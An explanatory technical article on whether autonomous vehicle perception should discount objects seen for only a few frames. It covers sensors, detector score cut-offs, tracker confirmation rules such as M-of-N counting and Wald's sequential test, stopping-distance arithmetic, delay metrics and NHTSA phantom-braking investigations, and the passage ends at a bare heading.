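# Temporal consistency checks in autonomous vehicle perception: should a car discount objects seen for only a few frames?

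## From sensor frames to a driving decision

A self-driving car's sensors produce a stream of separate readings, called frames, and its software has to work out from them which objects are really there. A temporal consistency check is any test of whether a detected object behaves over time as a real one should, persisting from one frame to the next and moving and changing the way real things do. The simplest check discounts an object until it has appeared in enough frames. Engineers need these checks both in automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task within set limits, and in driver assistance systems (ADAS), which support a human who remains responsible.

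A car is travelling at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans. Its LiDAR, a laser scanner on the roof, completes ten sweeps, or frames, a second. One frame shows an empty lane. The next shows a small cluster of points 25 metres ahead in the car's lane, about as tall as a child. A tenth of a second later, the cluster is still there, 15 centimetres further to the left, and the car has travelled another 1.4 metres. The car has to decide whether to brake with only two frames of evidence. If the points came from a child who has just stepped out between two vans, it needs to brake immediately. If they came from a puff of exhaust, braking hard achieves nothing and may cause the car behind to hit it.

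### The sensors

LiDAR, radar and cameras supply most of the frames. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to each spot they hit. One sweep produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. A radar does the same with radio waves. It works in bad weather and can measure speed, but its coarse resolution and noise blur the shape of an object, as Li, Di and colleagues point out in *M³Detection* (2025). A camera captures colour and enough detail to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but a single image doesn't directly measure distance.

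Real cars carry many sensors. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Arizona, lists one LiDAR with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras on the Uber test car involved. Each radar alternated between a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65 metres. Only the narrow scan can reach an object 100 metres ahead, so a radar like that could miss even a solid, fully visible truck in every other scan.

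### From points to brakes

Engineers usually arrange the software as a chain. In the classical version, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), perception finds objects and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction forecasts their movement over the next several seconds, planning picks a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

The detector first turns each frame into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) introduced a widely used detector called CenterPoint. It divides the space around the car into small cells, and a neural network turns the points in those cells into overhead maps, one for each class. The software places the centre of a pedestrian at each peak in the pedestrian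 map, and the height of the peak sets the confidence score. The child-sized cluster might score 0.5.

Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which documents a large open-source driving system, gives 0.35 as the score cut-off for the system's main CenterPoint model. A cluster that scores 0.34 goes no further by this route, so faint objects are filtered by score before any software counts the frames they appear in. The score is not quite the probability that an object exists. In the two-stage version of CenterPoint, part of the score measures how well the box fits the object, so a real pedestrian with a poorly fitted box can score lower.

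The tracker links boxes from successive frames that seem to belong to one object into a track, a record with an identity number, a position, a speed and a class. CenterPoint shifts each new box back to where the object should have been one frame earlier, then links it to the nearest existing track. A box with no match starts a new track. In the example, the first sweep starts a track and the second extends it. Many trackers, such as MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker*, treat a new track as tentative until enough detections have joined it, and Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* does not publish tentative objects by default. Prediction and planning may therefore still have no record of the child.

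Each track includes a class label. Autoware uses different motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and large vehicles, so the label affects the software's prediction of how the object will move. The software calculates speed from the change in position. An object that moves 15 centimetres in 0.1 seconds is travelling at 1.5 metres a second, a walking pace. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) explains that prediction uses these past positions to estimate a vehicle's speed and lane.

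The prediction stage uses the tracks, usually with a map, to forecast possible future paths. At a steady 50 km/h, the car will reach the cluster about 1.7 seconds after the second sweep. At 1.5 metres a second, the child will have moved about 2.5 metres by then, which is most of the width of a lane. So whether the system forecasts a collision or a near miss may depend on that one 15-centimetre shift. The planning stage uses the forecast, the map and the car's own motion to choose between holding speed, slowing down and steering around, then sends the chosen path to the controls.

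The usual criticism of building the software as a chain of modules is that early errors carry into later stages. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection errors propagate through tracking into prediction, and how useful context is lost between modules. If the detector misses the child in the second sweep, there is no second position from which to measure movement, and so no good basis for predicting the child's path. Some developers, including Wayve and NVIDIA according to the paper, have responded by training one network to go from sensor data straight to a planned path. Such an end-to-end system need not contain explicit tracks whose frames an engineer could count. It still has to give brief evidence some weight, but engineers can't look up that weight in a settings file.

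### Why a detection may be brief

The most worrying case is a real object that has only just come into view. The NTSB gives the example of a pedestrian who darts out from a hidden position in front of the car, when gentle changes of course may not be enough. Autoware's software keeps a separate grid map of blind spots because objects can suddenly emerge from them. Such an object has a short record because it was hidden until then, so the short record is not a sign of a false detection.

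Partly hidden objects are detected more intermittently. When a cyclist passes behind a line of parked cars, their head and shoulders may be visible, disappear behind a van, and then reappear, so the detector gets enough points in some frames and too few in others.

Distance has a similar effect. The laser beams fan out, so an object twice as far away returns roughly a quarter as many points. The Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, comes from cars whose main LiDAR has 64 beams and yields about 180,000 points every tenth of a second, according to Yin and colleagues. Even so, its harder difficulty level includes objects with a single point on them. With so few points, the confidence score fluctuates around the cut-off. An object that scores 0.37, 0.33 and 0.36 in three successive frames is reported as present, absent and present, although it was there throughout.

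Other detections are of objects that aren't there. A shop window or wet road can reflect a laser beam and make a car appear where there is none. LiDAR also picks up droplets in spray and exhaust, and the software can mistake the cloud for something solid. Autoware's camera and LiDAR pipeline has a filter specifically for clusters caused by raindrops. A camera-based detector can mistake a picture of a person on a billboard for a real person, because it may have learned to look only for a person's outline and colours. Sometimes the network makes an error that no one can explain. An attacker can also make an object appear on purpose, using a projector or false laser returns, which security researchers call an injection attack.

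Some unwanted detections are of real objects that do not matter for driving. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists cardboard floating in the air among the objects the software should recognise, but says newspapers and plastic bags do not count as obstacles. These objects would be hard to distinguish with only two sparse sweeps.

### False positives and false negatives

A perception system produces a false positive when it reports an object that is not there, called a phantom, and a false negative when it fails to report a real object. Discounting brief detections reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

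By the second sweep, the child and a puff of exhaust have each produced two detections, so a rule that only counts detections must treat them the same. If it requires two, it accepts both, and the exhaust becomes a false positive. If it requires three, the exhaust disperses before it qualifies, but the child is a false negative for at least another tenth of a second. To get both right at the second sweep, the rule must use something besides the count, such as the score, a second sensor, or the way the cluster moves.

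Real objects tend to stay in view, so a stricter rule usually delays their detection rather than missing them permanently. But if the half-hidden cyclist is detected only in every third frame, a rule that requires three detections in a row will never confirm him, however long he rides there. The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, because a picture on a billboard lasts as long as the billboard is in view and will pass any count. The rule separates long detections from short ones, which overlaps only partly with the difference between real and false.

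### Reporting, trusting the motion, acting

The question of whether to discount an object combines three decisions that a system can make separately: whether to report the object to the rest of the software, whether to trust the estimate of its motion, and whether to respond to it.

Autoware's format for passing objects to planning already records many of these uncertainties separately. According to Autoware's *Perception* page, each object carries a probability that it exists, a probability for each class label, a speed with a measure of its uncertainty, and a set of predicted paths with a confidence for each. An object's existence can therefore be nearly certain while its direction is almost unknown, as with the child. Suppose each of the two positions could be wrong by 10 centimetres. The true shift is then between 5 centimetres to the right and 35 to the left, so the child's speed could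 be anywhere from 0.5 metres a second back towards the kerb to 3.5 metres a second across the lane. The points themselves are much less uncertain than this speed.

Autoware's tracker follows this logic by default. It estimates a speed for objects of unknown class but does not publish their motion, so the planner receives an object's position but not where it is heading. Engineers can also configure whether the tracker relies on each detector's existence probability, class, size and orientation. For example, the detector that groups nearby laser points may start new tracks, but the tracker does not rely on its sizes or orientations.

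The decision to act depends on the consequences of the action as well as on the evidence. Lifting off the accelerator for a tenth of a second disrupts the drive far less than an emergency stop. A car can also act without any confirmed track. Autoware, for example, sends its planner the raw non-ground points as well as the finished objects, and these points need neither a label nor a history. Conversely, a car may have no reason to slow down for a pedestrian on the pavement, even if the software has tracked her for ten seconds and there is no doubt about her. In the scene with the vans, a sensible design might well treat the object's speed as unreliable, but still report the object and start to slow the car.

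### Detectors that take in several frames

The tracker counts detections across frames, so it has to wait for more frames. The detector may also take in several frames at once, but for a different purpose and without waiting.

*VADet* (Huang, Abdelzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. The software takes the last few sweeps, corrects the older ones for the car's own movement, and merges them, usually tagging each point with its age. A parked car that might have had thirty points in one sweep now has a hundred or more. The detector can also estimate each object's speed, which it could not get from the positions in a single sweep. But merging smears moving objects. A car at 20 metres a second shifts 2 metres between sweeps, so its points in ten merged sweeps spread over an extra 18 metres of road. *VADet* addresses this by choosing the number of sweeps separately for each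 object, according to its speed and how densely the laser has sampled it.

The older sweeps contain no data on the child between the vans, but a multi-frame detector can still output a box from the first sweep in which she appears, because the method doesn't require a second. The detector uses extra frames to get a fuller picture of objects that were already in view, while a tracker that counts frames uses them to decide whether to accept an object at all. The two can also be combined. Li and colleagues use a tracker to look up where each object was in earlier frames, then refine the boxes with data from those places. They warn that a lost or mistaken track can make the detection worse.

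Merging lidar sweeps can make repeated detections weaker evidence than their count suggests. By default, Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint* fuses one past frame with the current one. If a reflection produces points in a single sweep and then disappears, a detector that merges two sweeps receives those points twice, first in the current frame and then in the past one. It could output a box both times, and the tracker would then record two detections from one reflection. Autoware's *PointCloud Densifier* guards against such leftover points by adding old points only where the current sweep also has some. Without such a safeguard, a rule that requires two detections in a row may be satisfied by evidence from a single sweep.

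## How a tracker decides that an object exists

Trackers differ in the evidence they need to confirm a tentative track. Some require a fixed number of detections. Others add up the evidence from each frame, so a strong detection can confirm the track sooner.

### The life of a track

After the first sweep that shows the child between the vans, her track is tentative. In every later sweep, the tracker predicts where she should be and looks for a box near that spot. Each match counts as a hit, and after enough hits the tracker marks the track confirmed and passes it to prediction and planning. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) introduced SORT, a small, fast camera tracker that works this way. SORT puts every new track through a probationary period, so that a false detection must recur before the tracker accepts it as an object.

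When a frame contains no box matching a confirmed track, the tracker keeps the track and moves it along at its last estimated speed, which engineers call coasting. If a box then appears near the predicted position, the track keeps the same identity number. Coasting keeps the half-hidden cyclist on the list of objects while he is behind a van, but the prediction gets worse the longer it runs. If he was riding at 5 metres a second and stops behind the van, the track is 2.5 metres away from him half a second later.

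Trackers differ widely in how long they keep a track without new detections. Bewley and colleagues delete a track after a single missed frame, because assuming constant speed predicts people's movement poorly and because early deletion saves computation. A person who reappears gets a new identity. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) describes a multi-camera system that keeps predicting an object's position through short gaps. It also stores the projected path of each lost object, so a new track that fits the path can inherit the object's identity and history. The system can also start a track from another camera's detections before the object enters the first camera's view.

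Trackers usually delete an unmatched tentative track sooner than a confirmed one. The motorway tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) deletes a tentative track after 0.2 seconds without a match and a confirmed one after 0.5 seconds. To be confirmed, a track needs five hits and must be at least half a second old. A car at 120 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time.

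### Counting hits

The usual confirmation rule, called M-of-N, confirms a track if at least M of N successive frames contain a matching detection. MathWorks software stores a track's recent history as ones and zeros, so a track with a single hit is stored as 1 0 0 0 0. Some trackers require consecutive hits. In *GNN3DMOT* (2020), one miss before confirmation resets the count to zero, and *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) also counts consecutive hits.

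If each frame contains a detection with probability p, independently of the other frames, the probability of passing the rule in a given window is

P(pass) = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from M to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N frames contain the hits.

Suppose that in each frame the detector finds a real object with probability 0.9 and reports a false one at a given place with probability 0.01. A 2-of-3 rule passes the real object with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%, and the false one with probability 0.03%. A 3-of-3 rule passes 72.9% of real objects and 0.0001% of false ones.

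At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, a tracker that accepted every detection would raise 360 false alarms an hour at that one place. The 3-of-3 rule cuts this to about 0.04 an hour, or one every 28 hours. This large reduction for only two extra frames explains why such a crude rule is so popular. But a car watches many places at once, and with a thousand of them, the rule would still let through about 36 false alarms an hour.

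The 72.9% figure is less serious than it sounds, because an object that fails in one window gets another chance with the next frame. On average, a real object needs 3.7 frames to collect three hits in a row and 2.2 frames to collect two hits out of three. Both rules take longer when the object is hard to see, and the gap between them widens. If the detector finds a half-hidden pedestrian in only half of the frames, the 2-of-3 rule takes 4.7 frames on average and the 3-of-3 rule takes 14, which is well over a second.

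Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, measured the trade-off on real recordings. Their tracker, AB3DMOT, links LiDAR boxes from KITTI, a public set of driving data with frames 0.1 seconds apart. They tested it on cars with three confirmation rules and left everything else unchanged:

| Matches required | False positives | Missed detections | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
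| 1 | 797 | 693 | 82.2% |
| 3 | 365 | 788 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 278 | 988 | 84.9% |

Raising the required number of matches from one to three removed 432 false boxes and added 95 misses. Weng and colleagues chose three because going to five removed only 87 more false boxes and added another 200 misses.

That choice is right for the benchmark, but the accuracy score subtracts one point for every false box, missed car or switched identity. Failing to report a car for two frames lowers the score equally whether the car is pulling out ten metres ahead or parked at the far edge of the sensor's range. The experiment shows that the benefit of extra frames shrinks quickly, but it can't show how many frames a car should wait before it brakes.

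### When false detections repeat

The figure of one false alarm every 28 hours depends on false detections being independent from one sweep to the next, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. A shop window that reflects the laser in one sweep will probably reflect it in the next, because the car moves little between sweeps.

Suppose false detections still occupy the place in 1% of frames, but a reflection that appears in one frame stays for the next with probability 0.8. The chance of a false detection in three consecutive frames is now 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%. Over an hour, or 36,000 frames, about 230 three-frame windows pass the 3-of-3 rule, instead of 0.04. Many of these windows overlap, so they come from about 46 separate reflections, but that is still far too many for a car that brakes for each one.

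Requiring more hits in a row helps much less than before. A requirement of five would still let through about 30 reflections an hour, while a real object would pass at the first attempt only 59% of the time. If an attacker can hold a phantom in place for several seconds, it will pass any count that is practical for a car to use.

Real detections aren't independent from frame to frame either. If a dark coat or a parked van makes the detector miss a pedestrian in one frame, it will often miss her in the next for the same reason. So the 97.2% is also too optimistic, and the average waits are too short for people the detector misses several frames in a row.

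### Weighing the evidence

A count treats every hit as equal, and it ignores how surprising a miss is. A tracker can instead keep a running total for each track, called the track score. Each detection adds

log(P(detection if real) / P(detection if false)).

A miss adds the logarithm of the same kind of ratio, using the probabilities of no detection. With the numbers above, a hit adds ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, and a miss adds ln(0.1/0.99), or about −2.3.

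The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s where to put the limits. In his sequential test, the engineer chooses α, the share of false tracks that the tracker may confirm, and β, the share of real ones that it may reject. The tracker confirms a track when the total reaches about log((1 − β)/α) and deletes it when the total falls to about log(β/(1 − α)). It waits for another frame if the total is between the limits.

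With α at 0.1% and β at 1%, the limits are 6.9 and −4.6. Two hits give 9.0, so the tracker confirms the child in the second sweep. A hit, a miss and a hit give 6.7, just below the upper limit, so the tracker needs another hit. A hit followed by four misses gives −4.7, and the tracker drops the track. The tracker therefore decides faster in clear cases than in doubtful ones. If the frames are independent, Wald's test needs the fewest frames on average among tests with the same two error rates.

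If false detections aren't independent from frame to frame, the test needs different probabilities. For the reflection that persists with probability 0.8, the first hit still adds 4.5, but the second adds only log(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, because a false detection would probably have repeated as well. The tracker would need about 21 further hits, or two seconds, to reach 6.9. A tracker that wrongly assumed independence would add 4.5 again and confirm the reflection in the second frame. So a more sophisticated formula doesn't solve the problem of persistent phantoms by itself. Even with the correct probabilities, persistence alone provides almost no evidence against this kind of error.

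*IMM-MOT* (2025), a 3D tracking framework, starts and ends tracks using a damped score based on whether detections matched the track over a window of frames. This is meant to avoid a hard cut-off on detection scores, which discards weak boxes even when they come from real objects.

### How a strong detection can shorten the wait

The track score can also use the detector's confidence. Suppose a real object gets a high-scoring box in 60% of frames and a low-scoring box in 30%, while a false detection at the same place gets a high score in only 0.05% of frames and a low score in 0.95%. The total detection rates are the same as before, but a high-scoring box now adds log(0.6/0.0005), or 7.1, which is enough to confirm the track at once. A low-scoring box adds 3.5, so the tracker needs two of them to confirm the track.

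Many trackers use a simpler method with two confidence thresholds. They often require higher confidence to start a track than to continue one, according to the survey *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026). A low-confidence box is better evidence of a person where the tracker has already predicted one than where it has not.

*ByteTrack* (2021) introduced a well-known tracker built on this difference. It first matches boxes that score above 0.6 to existing tracks, then tries to match the weaker boxes to the remaining tracks. Only an unmatched box above 0.6 can start a new track. On a set of pedestrian videos, the tracker made 159 identity switches, compared with 291 for SORT. On driving video, accuracy rose from 30.9 to 39.4 when the tracker compared only the overlap of boxes, but identity switches also rose, from about 10,000 to 28,000. Adding a comparison of appearance reduced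 them to about 9,000.

MathWorks' *trackerjpda system object* confirms a track immediately if its detection arrives with a known class. This saves time when the detector recognises a pedestrian in the first frame, but it relies heavily on the label being correct. The tracker would also immediately confirm a picture of a person on a billboard if the detector labelled it "pedestrian".

Trackers also have rules that make it harder to start a track. The survey describes one, occlusion-aware initialisation, which blocks a new track if its box overlaps too much with an existing one. Autoware has a similar rule for existing tracks. When two with known labels overlap by more than a set amount, it removes the younger one. These rules prevent one object from becoming two tracks, but they could also suppress a real new object, such as a child walking so close to an adult that their boxes overlap in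 the camera image.

### A probability that the object exists

Wald's limits don't account for how likely an object was to be there before any detection. A tracker can include this as a prior probability and update it with each frame. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian at a particular spot is 1 in 10,000 before the first detection. If frames are independent and the earlier detection rates apply, one hit raises the probability to 0.9%, a second to 45% and a third to 98.6%.

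Integrated probabilistic data association keeps a number like this, called the existence probability, for every track. Before each frame, the tracker lowers it slightly, since the object may have left. It then raises or lowers it according to the detections near the predicted position. If several detections could belong to the track, the tracker gives each a weight instead of choosing one. MathWorks offers a version that confirms and deletes tracks by this probability, and the LiDAR maker Blickfeld uses a default confirmation level of 0.75. In the example, the pedestrian would reach that level on the third hit.

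Ding, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *OptiPMB*, use existence probability in a 3D tracker for driving. If r is the current probability and s is the chance that the object is still in the scene, the predicted probability is r × s. If d is the chance of detecting an object that is there, a miss changes the predicted probability r⁺ to

r⁺ × (1 − d) / (1 − r⁺ × d).

For pedestrians in nuScenes, another public driving dataset, the tracker uses 0.99 for s and 0.8 for d. If it was certain that a pedestrian existed, the probability of existence drops to 95% after one missed detection and 77% after two.

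But a miss means little if something was blocking the view. Ding and colleagues therefore count the LiDAR points inside the predicted box and reduce d when there are fewer than expected. With no points, d falls to 0.4 for a pedestrian, and two misses leave the existence probability at 96%. A separate limit still removes the pedestrian from the tracker's output after two consecutive misses, however high the probability is.

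If an unmatched box scores above the threshold for its class, this tracker immediately starts a track and sets its existence probability to 1. It keeps a weaker box for a few frames as a possible object, and a later detection nearby can turn it into a track. For pedestrians in nuScenes, the threshold is 0.2, which is also the score below which the tracker discards boxes. Every new pedestrian box that survives this first filter can therefore start a track in its first frame.

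The tracker discounts these young tracks by multiplying the detection score by 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of frames the track has existed. If a child's box scores 0.5 in every frame, the track's confidence is 0.32 in the first frame, 0.43 in the second and 0.48 in the third. Ding and colleagues use this confidence for benchmark scoring, not for driving, but a tracker can use the same method to give a brief object less weight without hiding it from the rest of the software.

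In a benchmark comparison using the same detector, the tracker made 423 fewer identity switches than an earlier tracker of the same family and was more accurate. Several parts of the design changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting tracks immediately. It does show that a tracker can start tracking pedestrians without the fixed wait and still perform about as well as the best trackers.

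### Default settings in seconds

The time a tracker takes to confirm an object depends on both the number of frames it requires and the sensor's frame rate. Three successive frames span 0.2 seconds from first to last on a LiDAR that makes ten sweeps a second, but only 0.07 seconds on a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. The same frame requirement therefore makes the wait three times as long on the LiDAR as on the camera.

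The documented settings of some open trackers and driving systems vary widely. The last two rows are for Autoware and for Apollo, an open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes the platform's older LiDAR and radar pipeline.

| System | What a new track needs | How long a lost track lasts |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | A probationary period of unstated length | 1 frame, or 0.03 s at 30 frames a second |
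| AB3DMOT | 3 matches, or 0.2 to 0.3 s at 10 frames a second | 2 frames, or 0.2 s |
| ByteTrack | One unmatched box above 0.6 | 30 frames, or 1 s at 30 frames a second |
| OptiPMB, cars in KITTI | One unmatched box of at least 0.65, or weaker boxes that repeat | Output stops at the fifth miss, or 0.5 s |
| Autoware | No count documented | 1 s |
| Apollo | No count documented | A separate time for each sensor, with no values given |

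The range for AB3DMOT reflects an ambiguity in the paper. Weng and colleagues say that an unmatched detection must find matches in the next three frames, which would take 0.3 seconds. But they also say that a setting of one creates a track immediately, which implies that the first detection counts and that a setting of three takes 0.2 seconds. Descriptions of SORT differ more seriously. The pseudocode in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), another survey, has no probation and creates a track from every unmatched detection. An engineer who copied it would get a tracker that treats every false detection as a real object.

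For cars in KITTI, OptiPMB sets s, the chance that a car is still in the scene, to 1. As a result, once a track's existence probability has reached 1, no number of misses can lower it. The track leaves the output only because the tracker also counts misses.

Apollo's older pipeline filters objects mainly before tracking. It removes clusters that score below 0.1 or contain fewer than three points, then opens a new track for any detection that doesn't match an existing one. When it combines the sensors, it keeps an object as long as at least one sensor's result for it remains. A pedestrian the LiDAR has lost can therefore stay on the object list because the radar still detects her, but a stale radar return can also keep an object on the list after it has left.

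Autoware keeps a track for at most one second without a detection, but the track's existence probability may fade sooner. A code change from August 2025 gives that probability a half-life of 0.5 seconds, according to a copy of the change's description on CodeScene. At that rate, a probability of 0.8 would fall to 0.2 after a second without a detection. Autoware's documentation doesn't specify how many detections turn a tentative object into a published one, so an engineer would have to read the code or run a test to find out how long the tracker would take to report the child to the planner.

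## The cost of waiting and the cost of braking for nothing

Waiting a few frames matters only if it uses up distance the car needs for braking. A 0.4-second wait can be harmless if a pedestrian steps out 80 metres ahead, but it can lead to a serious injury if she steps out at 15 metres.

### How much road a frame costs

Suppose a car acts on the Nth detection of a pedestrian, and the detector finds her in every frame. With frames Δt seconds apart, the car waits (N − 1)Δt after the first detection. Computation and the build-up of brake pressure take another t₀ seconds. The car covers all of that time at its original speed v. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes a distance of v²/2a. The total stopping distance is

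d = v(t₀ + (N − 1)Δt) + v²/2a.

A car travelling at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h, or 30 mph) takes 12.8 metres to stop once it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It covers another 2.7 metres during the 0.2 seconds of latency before the brakes act, so it needs 15.5 metres to stop if it acts on the first frame. At ten frames a second, each extra frame it waits for adds 1.34 metres.

Now a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and stays in the car's path. The car can't quite stop even if it acts at once. If x is the distance to her, the car hits her at a speed u given by

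u² = v² − 2a(x − v(t₀ + (N − 1)Δt)).

| Frame acted on | Stopping distance | Impact speed | Impact energy, compared with acting on the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 m | 2.7 m/s (10 km/h) | 1 |
| 2 | 16.8 m | 5.1 m/s (18 km/h) | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 18.2 m | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) | 6.3 times |
| 4 | 19.5 m | 8.0 m/s (29 km/h) | 8.9 times |
| 5 | 20.9 m | 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) | 11.6 times |

The first extra frame raises the impact speed the most, nearly doubling it. Each extra frame removes 1.34 metres of braking and so leaves the car with the same extra energy at impact, but that energy adds more speed when the car would otherwise have almost stopped.

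Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, estimated from US crashes in the 1990s that the risk of severe injury reaches 10% at an impact speed of 26 km/h, 25% at 37 km/h and 50% at 50 km/h. The pedestrian's risk is therefore just under 10% if the car acts on the third frame, and between 10% and 25% if it acts on the fifth. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2024 that vehicles with taller fronts injure pedestrians more seriously at a given speed, so the risks from a modern pickup are probably higher.

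A human driver would do worse in this case. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues showed 49 people dashcam clips, adjusting their length to find how much each person needed to see. Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard and 388 to choose which way to steer. Drivers aged 55 to 69 needed 403 and 605. These times exclude moving a hand or foot. Other studies put the full response of an attentive driver at about 1.5 seconds. In that time, the car in the example would travel 20 metres and hit the pedestrian at full speed. A car that waits for five frames starts braking after 0.6 seconds. That is a reasonable defence of a short confirmation rule if the standard is a human driver, but the pedestrian is still hurt more than if the car had braked without waiting.

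If the pedestrian steps out 80 metres ahead instead, the car stops with 64 metres to spare after braking on the first frame and 59 metres after braking on the fifth. It could wait almost five seconds and still stop in time. The extra frames are also more useful at that distance, because she returns only about a twenty-eighth as many laser points as at 15 metres.

This slack shrinks quickly as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car needs 70 metres to stop even if it acts on the first frame, so with a stationary object 80 metres ahead, it can wait only three more frames. If it acts on the fifth frame, it hits the object at 5.7 m/s. Waiting a full second, as Uber's test car did when it suppressed braking, would use up 30 metres at this speed.

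How long the car can wait also depends on the road surface. The child between the vans was 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. On a dry road, with the same latency and brakes as above, the car could wait 0.6 seconds after the first sweep and still stop just before reaching her. On a wet road where it can slow at only 4 m/s², it would hit her at about 4 m/s even if it acted on the first sweep.

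These figures assume that the detector never misses. If it detects the half-hidden pedestrian in only half of the frames, the 3-of-3 rule takes 14 frames on average to confirm her. If she is 15 metres ahead, a car that acts on the eleventh frame or later hits her before it starts to brake.

### How researchers measure the delay

Ordinary accuracy scores barely fall when a detector is slow to find an object. If a pedestrian is in view for 300 frames and the detector misses her only in the first ten, it has still found her in 97% of the frames. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) proposed a measure called average delay, based on the number of frames between an object's first appearance and its first detection. Most of the video detection methods they tested drastically increased the delay but hardly changed average precision, the standard accuracy score.

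The nuScenes tracking benchmark has a similar measure in seconds, called track initialisation duration. It runs from the start of an object's labelled track until the tracker first detects the object. If the tracker never does, the whole length of the track counts as delay. No other measure in a major driving benchmark comes closer to capturing the delay a confirmation rule adds. But nuScenes objects are labelled only twice a second, so the measure can't distinguish a tracker that reports a pedestrian after 0.1 seconds from one that takes 0.4. In the 15-metre example, those delays lead to impacts at 5.1 m/s and 9.1 m/s respectively.

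Neither measure includes the time the software spends computing. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) accounts for it by comparing the system's latest available output at each moment with the true positions of objects at that moment. A slow detector scores badly because the objects have moved by the time it finishes. *Are We Ready for Vision-Centric Driving Streaming Perception?* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used the same method on nuScenes and increased the dataset's labels from two a second to twelve. At the higher rate, a tracker that waits half a second before reporting a new object misses it at about six labeled moments instead of one.

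A delay figure means little without a false alarm rate, because a detector that reports objects everywhere has no delay. Like the accuracy score, an average delay gives near and distant objects equal weight. The delay for objects that first appear within stopping distance would be more useful for setting a confirmation rule.

### Phantom braking on public roads

The opposite problem is phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that does not exist. The fullest public records of it come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which since February 2022 has investigated Tesla and Honda cars with driver assistance systems.

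| Vehicles | Investigation opened | Cars covered | Complaints to NHTSA | Alleged crashes | Injury incidents | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | February 2022 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 with no action by Tesla |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | February 2022 | About 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis opened in April 2024 |
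| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | March 2024 | 295,125 | 106 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Engineering analysis opened in January 2025 |

The crash and injury counts for the CR-V and Accord include reports from Honda as well as complaints to the regulator.

The Tesla cases involved cruise control, including Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not the separate emergency braking system. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents and no crashes after including Tesla's own records and removing duplicates. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

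Some of the data fitted Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The fall is consistent with a software fix, but it doesn't show what the fix changed. Tesla could have improved the detector, made the car wait longer before reacting or made it brake less readily.

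In the Honda cases, which concern emergency braking, drivers did report crashes. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), which opened the CR-V and Accord investigation, listed 278 complaints, six crashes and six injury incidents. By April 2024, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 consumer complaints as of the same date, which probably includes reports that customers made to Honda.

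The regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. It did the same for the Insight and Passport after reviewing 475 reports (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). The CarComplaints page *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* lists that second case as pending, with no recall. Honda suggested that some customers may have misunderstood the system and its limits. Many customers said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal.

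Trucks have the same problem, though with fewer recorded cases. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026), in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes a federal investigation of Freightliner trucks that began in May 2023 with 18 complaints and remains active. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane.

### What the complaints cannot show

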